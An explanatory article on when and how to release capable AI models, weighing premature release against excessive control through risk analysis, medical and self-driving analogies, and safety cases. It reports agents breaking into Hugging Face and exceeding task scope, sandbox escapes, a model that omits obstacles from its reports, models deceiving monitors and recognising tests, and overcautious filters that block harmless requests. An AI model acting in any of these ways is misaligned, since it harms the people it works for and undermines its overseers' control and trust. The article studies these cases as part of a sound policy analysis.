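# When to Release Capable AI Systems: The Arguments over Premature Release and Excessive Control

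## What is decided when an AI system is released

Release, in AI policy, means making an AI system available to people outside the organisation that built it. The core of such a system is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have argued over how soon and how widely to release the most capable models. Some argue that it is irresponsible to release systems that can act on their own until they have adequate safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Others argue that withholding and restricting capable systems harms the people who would have put them to good use.

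A developer usually decides not only whether to release an AI system but also who gets access, in what form, when, and with what safeguards. On 9 November 2026 the American company Anthropic released one model under two names, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. Customers send requests to the model on Anthropic's or a cloud provider's computers and do not receive its weights. Before the launch, the British government's AI Security Institute and two other outside bodies tested the model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable also has classifiers, separate programs that check requests or answers and block those flagged as dangerous. If a user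 asks Fable for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), an older, weaker model replies.

The four parts depend on one another. Anthropic says it can offer Fable to everybody because of the model's safeguards. A company with less trust in its classifiers could have chosen a smaller group of users or a later date.

### The range of release options

The form of access has the greatest effect on what a developer can do after release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviews five years of published systems and arranges the forms of access in six steps from closed to open.

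| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can still monitor, change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Everything, since nobody else runs the model |
| Staged | A smaller model, or access for fewer people, first | Depends on the form of each stage; the developer can always hold back the next one |
| Hosted | A chat page or app | It can log requests, cap their number, update the model, close accounts and end the service |
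| Programming interface (API) | A connection for customers' own programs, sometimes with the option to train the model further | The same, though the model now works inside products that the developer does not run |
| Downloadable weights | A copy of the model | It can set licence terms, but cannot watch, repair or recall a copy |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | The same as for downloadable weights, and others can also rebuild the model |

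Chat pages and programming interfaces are both hosted access in the wider sense, because the model stays on computers where the developer or a cloud provider can monitor use and end it. Meta took down the public demo of its Galactica language model within three days, after users pointed out that it could produce disinformation. Hosting does not give complete control. Customers can share passwords, and some find jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Outsiders can also learn what the developer never published, as when the research collective EleutherAI worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by sending them test questions.

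Developers have far more control over a model they offer through a programming interface than over one they offer for download. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect odd patterns, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. With open weights, which anyone may download, the developer loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy and so cannot reverse the release. Safety tests done before the release also lose much of their value, because people may end up running a version that someone else has retrained.

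The choice of who gets access is partly separate from the choice of release form. A developer can limit a chat service to selected users, or share a model's weights only with selected researchers. Solaiman considers limits on who receives weights unreliable because any recipient can pass the file on, though she thinks they still create some barrier. She also describes the drawbacks of more closed systems. Outside researchers can examine a hosted model only through the access its owner provides, and can hardly examine a fully closed one at all, so the public has to rely on the company's own description. Power also becomes concentrated in the few firms that can afford to build such systems.

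The company that built a fully closed model may still use it every day. Use of a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model.

### How staged release changed its meaning

Staged release means releasing a system in steps, with time to learn between them. In 2019, OpenAI published four increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, studying possible misuse between releases. The company could learn from each version before publishing a larger one, but it could not withdraw weights it had already published. A weak model's abilities may also be no guide to what a stronger one can do.

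Today "release" usually means widening access to a single hosted model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* describes a typical case from September 2026. Companies in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, received GPT-6 Astra first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days. GPT-5.6 followed a similar sequence earlier that year. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI began with a preview for "trusted partners", which the US government had requested so that it could assess the model, and opened the model to the public on 9 July.

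Staged release can also mean changing the form of access at each stage. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing research papers first, then opening a programming interface, and releasing the weights last, once people better understand the system's safety. This plan needs good security in the early stages. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted version appeared.

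The newer practice improves on the GPT-2 method because the first users try the same model that the public will later get, and the developer can narrow access again if something goes wrong. But vetted partners do not behave like the general public, and a stage of a few days leaves little time to learn anything. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. A short first stage can catch technical faults and obvious abuse, but probably not much more.

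Some staged releases begin with defender-first access, in which people who protect computer systems or other vital services get a model before everyone else so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview.

### Two ways to get the decision wrong

A developer can release an AI system too early, or withhold or restrict it too much. Both errors depend on a comparison between the harm that a further precaution, such as a month of testing or a stricter filter, would prevent and the benefit that people would lose because of it. Releasing the system without the precaution is premature if the harm prevented would be greater than the benefit lost, and insisting on the precaution is excessive control if it would be smaller. A system is "safe enough" when no further precaution available would prevent harm greater than the benefit lost.

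| | Safe enough | Not safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | Sound release | Premature release |
| **Withheld or tightly restricted** | Excessive control | Sound restraint |

H should include only the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what would happen anyway with existing tools. If attackers can get a comparable capability from a substitute, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy, holding the system back prevents less harm. Substitutes also shrink B, because law-abiding users who can turn to a rival's model lose less from the delay.

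Developers cannot read off the right column of the table on the day of the decision, so they have to estimate it, using the vocabulary of risk management, the practice of reducing the likelihood and severity of harm to an acceptable level. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this requires a developer to consider a system's foreseeable misuse as well as its intended use, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They also compare two international standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, while ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities. The choice of definition affects the whole dispute because an assessment based on Guide 51 can count the harm from a premature release but has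 no obvious place for the benefits lost through excessive control.

Toh and Jain warn against giving unrestricted access to every more capable system, and equally against tightly restricting low-risk systems because of worries about the most advanced ones. During the limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI complained that such a process would keep the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders if it became permanent. Assessing this charge of excessive control would require estimates of both H and B.

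Several things resemble these errors but differ from them, including the release of a faulty product. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is more likely than its predecessor to report on its work without mentioning the obstacles it met. This is a defect, but the release was premature only if fixing it first would have prevented enough harm to outweigh the drawbacks of waiting. Conversely, a model can work exactly as its makers intended and still be released too early, if it is good at finding software flaws that nobody has yet repaired.

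Companies often have mixed reasons for delaying a release. They hold back models and technical details for fear of competitors as well as misuse, and a firm that waits for a better launch date makes nobody safer. How a developer uses the time is a better guide to whether a delay improves safety than how long it lasts. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections. Such a delay is a safeguard if the protections work.

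Excessive control can also occur after release, through safeguards that block too much. In its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that it had tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they intervened in under 5% of sessions on average. Help Net Security reports that by November, early testing of Fable 5.2 had shown about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1; Anthropic described the new safeguards as equally robust. If that description is right, many of the earlier blocks added very little safety. However, the figures come from Anthropic, and a count of blocks alone does not show how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

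### When the system can act by itself

Much of this vocabulary dates from when models only answered questions. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little human direction between them. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0 a system only responds to prompts, at level 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment. They would restrict access to systems at levels 3 and 4 even where other measures of capability would justify looser access, because they argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any one misuse or malfunction.

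Agents can cause harm through unauthorised action as well as through misuse. Misuse occurs when a system helps a person do something harmful. In unauthorised action, an agent oversteps the limits of its task to complete it, though the person may want something ordinary. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, treats the two as separate risks. Safeguards against misuse may do nothing to prevent unauthorised action. For example, checking customers' identities keeps out criminals, but an agent given a task by an honest hospital or bank can still do things nobody authorised.

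Developers have begun to measure how often models exceed their intended scope. OpenAI built a test around an incident in which its own models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment), and most of the tasks had no solution inside it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The trend is encouraging, but the two companies measured different things on their own tests. Both also found that their newest models show more signs of recognising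 a test, which Anthropic concedes makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Monitoring an agent while it works involves the same choice between too little control and too much. OpenAI's classifiers can stop activity that looks unauthorised, but the company told Fast Company Middle East and other outlets that they can also pause legitimate work. An agent can do damage even before it is released, as when models in testing broke into Hugging Face.

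### Where public releases stood in November 2026

The largest American developers all put new models on sale within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon to 10, 12 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to 17 November. The Chinese company Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. All eight are available only as hosted models, and only Mythos 5.2 requires customers to pass a verification programme or get access through one of Anthropic's business products.

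OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 nearly two months after it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical", the top level of its scale for cybersecurity capability. In one of its tests on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new Astra model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default limits on security requests. It acknowledges that these limits hamper some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

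Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had given a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training for security research (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*). The trade publication PYMNTS objected in *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* that comparable capabilities were now on open sale to both defenders and attackers. That is a fair description of the underlying model, but the limits around it affect how much of its capability ordinary customers can use. In early tests, both GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI adjusted their refusal settings before the launch.

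## How sure a developer should be before releasing

OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2 before launching it, but it could have released the model unchanged, held it back for longer or shelved it. People who worry about premature release and people who worry about excessive control can use the same rule to compare these options. For each option, they estimate the benefit, then subtract any loss from waiting and the possible harm multiplied by its probability. The best option has the highest result, which economists call its expected value. Most of the disagreement is about the estimates and about what to do when nobody has good ones.

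### A worked example

Suppose a model would bring 5 units of benefit, but releasing it today has a 6% chance of causing 100 units of harm beyond what would occur without the release. Delaying release for more safety work would lose 1.5 units of value and might cut the chance of harm to 2%.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 − 6 | −1 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
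| Delay, and the work succeeds | 5 − 1.5 − 2 | 1.5 |
| Delay, the work fixes nothing, and the developer releases anyway | 5 − 1.5 − 6 | −2.5 |

If the safety work would succeed, releasing now is premature, because a delay would prevent expected harm of 4 and lose only 1.5 in value. Never releasing would be excessive control, because it gives up the value of 1.5 from releasing after a successful delay. But if the delay fixes nothing, releasing afterwards gives the worst result in the table.

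A developer does not know whether the work will succeed. If it has promised to release on a fixed date whatever happens, the delay is better than never releasing only if the work has a better than 62.5% chance of success. If it is willing to cancel when the work fails, it loses only the 1.5 it has spent, and a chance above 50% is enough. A delay is therefore worth more to a developer that tests the model again at the end and is prepared to act on a bad result. Companies do sometimes cancel, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

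Delaying release can still be the better choice when the claimed benefits are larger. If the benefit were 10 instead of 5, releasing now would be worth 4, but a successful delay would be worth 6.5 as long as the loss from waiting were still 1.5. Someone who favours releasing now has to argue that waiting would lose more than 4, or that the extra work will achieve little. Both claims are sometimes true. The loss from waiting probably rises with the benefit, because people lose more by going without a more useful model.

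### Who has to prove what

Releasing the example model now would be worth 1 if the chance of harm is 4%, and −1 if it is 6%. Evidence about a new model will rarely establish which figure is right, so the decision depends largely on who carries the burden of proof. The model stays unreleased if the developer must show that the chance is below 5%, but the developer may release it if those who want a restriction must show that the chance is above 5%.

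The usual argument for placing the burden on the developer is that the developer has the information. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) cites Jonathan Wiener, who accepts this reasoning but warns that it can lead to overregulation. The argument applies strongly to AI because a company can run thousands of tests on a model that outsiders have never seen.

The standard of proof matters as much as who must meet it. No developer can prove that a model will never cause serious harm, so a rule requiring such proof would amount to a ban. It is more reasonable to require developers to show, by methods that others accept, that the risk is below a stated level. For AI, neither the level nor the methods are settled.

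### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows enough about a new model to justify a figure as precise as 6%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes between risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but have at best rough probabilities. Under ignorance, they cannot list the outcomes. A chatbot's everyday mistakes are close to risk, because a developer can count them. Misuse by a skilled attacker involves uncertainty. Some of what agents do may belong under ignorance, since few people would have listed a break-in at Hugging Face as a possible result of a safety test.

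Maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, never releasing cannot end below 0, while releasing can end at −95, so maximin rules out release however unlikely the harm is. This makes it a poor general rule. The encyclopedia compares an option that yields 7 or 6 with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the 5 has a probability of only 1%.

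The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore reserves maximin for decisions that meet four conditions. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable, the feared outcomes must be realistic, the options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes, and the people deciding must care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. A developer could plausibly claim the first three for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The fourth is much harder to meet, because patients waiting for a treatment that the same model might help to find would care a great deal about losing that chance.

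The example also treats a loss of 100 the same whether or not anyone can repair it. Sunstein (2006) argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A developer that hosts its model keeps a similar option. It gives up the benefits of wider distribution but can still end access, though it cannot undo harm that has already happened. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a useful drug arrives.

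Finally, a single total doesn't show who gains and who is harmed. The philosopher Simon Caney objects to gambling on climate change because the people taking the risk would get nearly all of the benefit, while much of the harm would fall on poor countries. In an AI release, the developer and its customers may receive most of the 5, while a hospital that never bought the product may suffer part of the 100. Withholding a model raises a similar problem, because the company avoids blame for an accident while the people who would have benefited may never find out what they lost.

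### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the name governments give to acting before the evidence is complete. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and appears in at least fourteen international documents. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stronger form came out of a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where cause and effect are unproven, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

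Sunstein reports a finer division by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The last column below applies it to AI.

| Version | Rule | Possible meaning for an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | A government may require tests before anyone has shown that a model causes harm |
| Margin of safety | Keep activity below the level at which harm has appeared or seems likely | Release only models well short of the capabilities that worry testers |
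| Best available technology | Use the best protection there is, unless the activity poses no appreciable risk | Release with the strongest classifiers and monitoring available |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk | Withhold the model until the developer has shown this |

Sunstein agrees with the weak form but considers it a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will accept any burden. People buy smoke detectors without evidence that their house will burn down, and a developer doesn't need proof of a coming attack to install a classifier.

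His objection is to the strong form, under which any possible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Every course of action carries some such risk, including doing nothing. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. Taken literally, the strong form therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating. Applied to AI, it would forbid releasing a model because of the model's risks, and would also forbid delaying the release, because a month's delay could leave hospitals with software flaws that the model would have helped them find.

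Sunstein thinks the strong form seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice new dangers more than benefits that never arrive. They also overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, and an attack carried out with an AI system comes to mind more easily than a discovery delayed by a year because the attack makes the news.

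According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agricultural economist Alan Randall argues that the paralysis objection works only if every risk, however small, triggers the precautionary principle and the risks of acting and not acting are roughly equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers. Historical cases also suggest that the two risks are often far from equal. With asbestos, for example, regulators waited for scientific proof of lung disease until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

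Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. In 2003 he wrote that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, even though the expected loss is one life. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends special precautions against worst cases because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and the probabilities may be unknown.

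This exception is a good reason to hold back a model that could credibly help someone start a pandemic, but a weak reason to withhold one whose likely harms are spam and faulty code. Some advocates of faster release believe that delay also carries a catastrophic risk. Where it does, the exception doesn't clearly favor either choice, and the developer has to go back to comparing the harms on each side.

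### The proactionary principle and Collingridge's dilemma

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to precaution. It starts from people's freedom to innovate, which More considers critical to humanity, and puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. More says they should judge risks by the available science instead of popular perception, count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, and favour measures proportionate to the size and likelihood of the harm. He bases this partly on the history of the most important technologies, because hardly anyone understood how useful they would become when they were invented.

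More is right that a release decision should account for lost opportunities, and the people making it may well neglect them. But his principle works poorly for new dangers. There is little scientific evidence about a capability that appeared last month, and outsiders cannot easily gather evidence about a model that only its developer can run. A rule that makes critics prove their case therefore favours release most strongly when people know least about the model.

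The principle also works poorly for irreversible steps. Researchers might need to simulate the whole biosphere to predict what a new organism would do in the wild, and if they simply release it, they may be unable to get it back. But where good numbers exist, More's demand for proportion brings him close to the moderate supporters of precaution. He would have to accept the delay in the worked example if it was likely to succeed, because it gives up 1.5 to prevent 4.

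David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described in 1980 the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until many of them use it, so good numbers tend to come late. By then, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Supporters of restraint cite the dilemma as a reason to act early, while a developer can still change course easily. Supporters of release think it favors putting systems into use, because rules written before anyone has used a technology may address the wrong problems. Each side relies on one half of the dilemma, and neither half is enough to decide when to release.

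Collingridge's own answer was trial and error: introduce a technology in small, flexible steps, learn quickly and limit the harm from mistakes. Staged release of a hosted model fits this advice fairly well, but only as long as that harm stays small. An agent with access to a bank's systems can do a lot of damage in one afternoon, and customers who have built their business around a model will resist its withdrawal.

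### Medicines and the cost of each kind of mistake

Drug regulators have long had to decide how sure to be before a product is released. In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in some 10,000 children before the company withdrew it in West Germany in 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety. In 1962 Congress began requiring manufacturers to prove that a new drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe.

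Thalidomide is a clear case of premature release. Economists have since studied the opposite mistake, the "drug lag", in which patients suffer or die while a useful medicine awaits approval. Sunstein treats it as the most familiar example of a precaution that causes deaths, and cites work on it by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon. The victims of a late drug are much harder to identify than those of a bad one, so a regulator who fears criticism has a reason to be too strict.

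In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) estimated how strict the standard for approving a drug should be for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases, using a method that Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) had set out in a working paper of the same title. A trial can lead a regulator to approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error) or to reject one that does (a Type II error). Conventional trials limit the chance of a Type I error to 2.5%, whatever the disease, and typically accept a 20% chance of a Type II error.

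Montazerhodjat and Lo instead looked for the trial design with the lowest expected cost to patients:

Expected cost = ½ × (N·c₁·α + N·c₂·β + n·c₁ + n·γ·N·c₂)

Here α and β are the chances of a Type I and a Type II error, N is the number of patients with the disease, and n is the number of people in each of the trial's two groups. A useless drug with side effects does harm c₁ to each patient who takes it, and going without a drug that works does harm c₂ to each patient. The last two terms are harms from the trial itself. Participants may receive a useless drug, and each additional participant slightly delays a good drug for everyone else, by an amount that depends on γ. The ½ comes from the assumption that a drug is as likely to fail as to work.

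They used American data on deaths and disability to estimate the harms on a scale from 0 to 1. Side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07 for every disease, but the severity of the diseases varied widely, and so did the best level of strictness.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of approving a useless drug | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
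| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.06% | 1,633 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

The journal version gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the usual 2.5% threshold is far too strict for patients who will soon die without treatment and too lax for those who already have good treatments.

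The exact percentages depend on rough assumptions. The calculation uses the same average side effects for a toxic drug as for a mild one, though the toxic drug would call for a stricter threshold. That average also poorly reflects the risk of a disaster like thalidomide, which did its worst damage to the patients' children. Still, the general result that the right amount of proof depends on what people lose by waiting seems sound.

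For AI, this is a reason not to set a single threshold for every user and every capability. A developer might reasonably ask for less evidence before giving a model to cancer researchers than before releasing it to everyone. But the comparison with medicines fails in several ways. A drug mostly affects the patient, who can agree to the risk, whereas an AI system can harm people who never used it. A trial can measure a drug's effect on one disease, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single measure of benefit. People may also study a model to find ways of misusing it, a problem with no equivalent in treating a tumour. And a developer may replace its model several times in the years that a drug trial takes.

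### Self-driving cars and the cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of the harm done by waiting for a safer machine comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. It models road deaths in the United States under two policies, one that allows consumers to have self-driving cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and one that waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. The model covers 500 possible futures, which differ in how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive, and other factors.

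RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, improve with experience until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers trust these cars more and adopt them faster, so the cars account for 80% of all miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

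Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the study as finding that early introduction saved more lives over 15 years under nearly all conditions. Over the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths. The totals were comparable at best, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company and states that he had no influence on the work.

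Much of this follows from starting with cars that are 10% safer than human drivers. Such cars save lives from their first day, so delaying them leads to more deaths overall. The study does not show that society should accept cars that are worse than human drivers so that they can learn. Kalra also warned that public anger over a single crash could halt the industry, and thought the right time for release was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect.

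An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 tested that warning. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of failing to show officials the footage of the dragging, which Cruise denied at the time. Cruise soon halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

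Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept carrying passengers and expanded, so the industry as a whole did not halt. The regulator suspended Cruise partly because of the crash and partly because it no longer trusted what the company told it. An early release may depend as much on reporting accidents honestly as on having few of them.

Self-driving cars, like AI agents, act in the world and can improve through use. The main difference is that cars have a clear standard of comparison. Governments count road deaths and miles driven, so in principle anyone can work out whether a self-driving car is safer than a human driver. Nobody has a comparable figure for an agent that writes software, answers patients' questions and searches for security flaws.

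The harm from a car crash is also limited to the people nearby, whereas a fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of organisations at once, and attackers can look for such faults on purpose. Developers learn from wider use of both cars and AI systems, but wider use of an AI system also teaches attackers how to defeat it. The RAND result therefore applies best to narrow uses of AI in which people can measure the current rate of error, such as reading medical scans, and least to cyberattacks.

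### What a safety case can show

Even with a clear threshold, somebody has to establish that a particular system meets it. In 2017, Kalra and Groves said there was no accepted way to do this for self-driving cars. Some other industries use a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators require one from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

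A safety case starts with a main claim and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the model in the worked example, the main claim might be that public access through the developer's own servers carries at most a 2% chance of the serious harm. The developer could support this by arguing that the model cannot do the dangerous task. If it can, the developer would have to argue that classifiers block such requests, or that monitoring would catch an attack in time to stop it. The developer would then present test results for each claim and explain why those results are good evidence. Reviewers can see which claim the whole argument depends on much more easily than they could from a long list of test scores.

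People disagree about how much such an argument can prove for an AI system. One difficulty is that tests are bad at ruling out rare failures. Anthropic's sandbox test used more than 1,800 scenarios. Passing all of 1,800 independent scenarios would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 600. An agent that performed a million tasks a day could still fail at more than 1,600 of them. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful now that the newest models show more signs of recognising a test.

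A safety case also has to state the setting in which a model will be used, but a general-purpose model has no fixed setting. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and which other systems it works with. They consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for such models. A developer can partly address this by limiting the safety claim to certain users and tools, and writing a new safety case before widening access. That would suit staged release if the stages were long enough.

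The people who write a safety case may set out to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. An AI company faces a similar temptation, and it also has a financial interest in concluding that its model is safe. Outside reviewers help if they can examine the model for themselves and have the power to reject the company's argument.

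Supporters of faster release object that a safety case can show that a risk is below a chosen limit, but not that the limit is right. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of limit at the planning stage of risk management, where an organisation also decides which effects to emphasise and whom to consult. If a developer sets the limit without considering what people lose by waiting, it could produce an excellent safety case and still release too late. One remedy would be to ask anyone who wants to withhold a model for a similar document, with an estimate of the benefits lost and the evidence behind it.

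## The argument against release without adequate safeguards

Anyone who wants a developer to withhold a model should be able to set out the reasons claim by claim, as a safety case does for a release. The argument against releasing a system without adequate safeguards has five premises:

1. The system can cause serious harm.
2. Much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.
3. Some of it could not be undone.
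4. Nobody has shown that the safeguards are adequate.
5. Waiting would improve the safeguards at an acceptable cost.

If all five premises are true, the developer should wait. People who make the argument often leave out the premise about waiting, but without it a delay could be worse than an immediate release.

### Who makes the argument

In November 2026, some of the people building AI models were arguing against releasing them without adequate safeguards. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays an investigation by the news site Axios, which cited more than two dozen sources. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI said some unreleased models were too dangerous to release safely. In tests, some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* adds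 that several employees fear executives will put profit before safety.

Others made the argument more simply. Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, said that companies should not release technology they cannot control. The activist Melanie D'Arrigo wanted them to "pull the plug". Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that some researchers inside the companies would restrict access to the most advanced systems, while others question whether anyone should train stronger ones before safety methods improve. The case for stopping training also assumes that a model is dangerous even if the public never gets it. Anthropic accepts something close to this, and its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

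The developers also accept a conditional version of the main argument. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls for "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". OpenAI and its critics therefore disagree less about the principle than about whether a particular model's protections are sufficient and who should decide.

### Serious harm, and who suffers it

Some of the best public evidence of dangerous capabilities comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and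 cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

However, the simulated network differed from a real company's. Nobody was monitoring it for intruders, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models more initial internal access than AISI had intended. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Infobae reports that the 15 hardest challenges again went unsolved when Irregular tested GPT-6.2.

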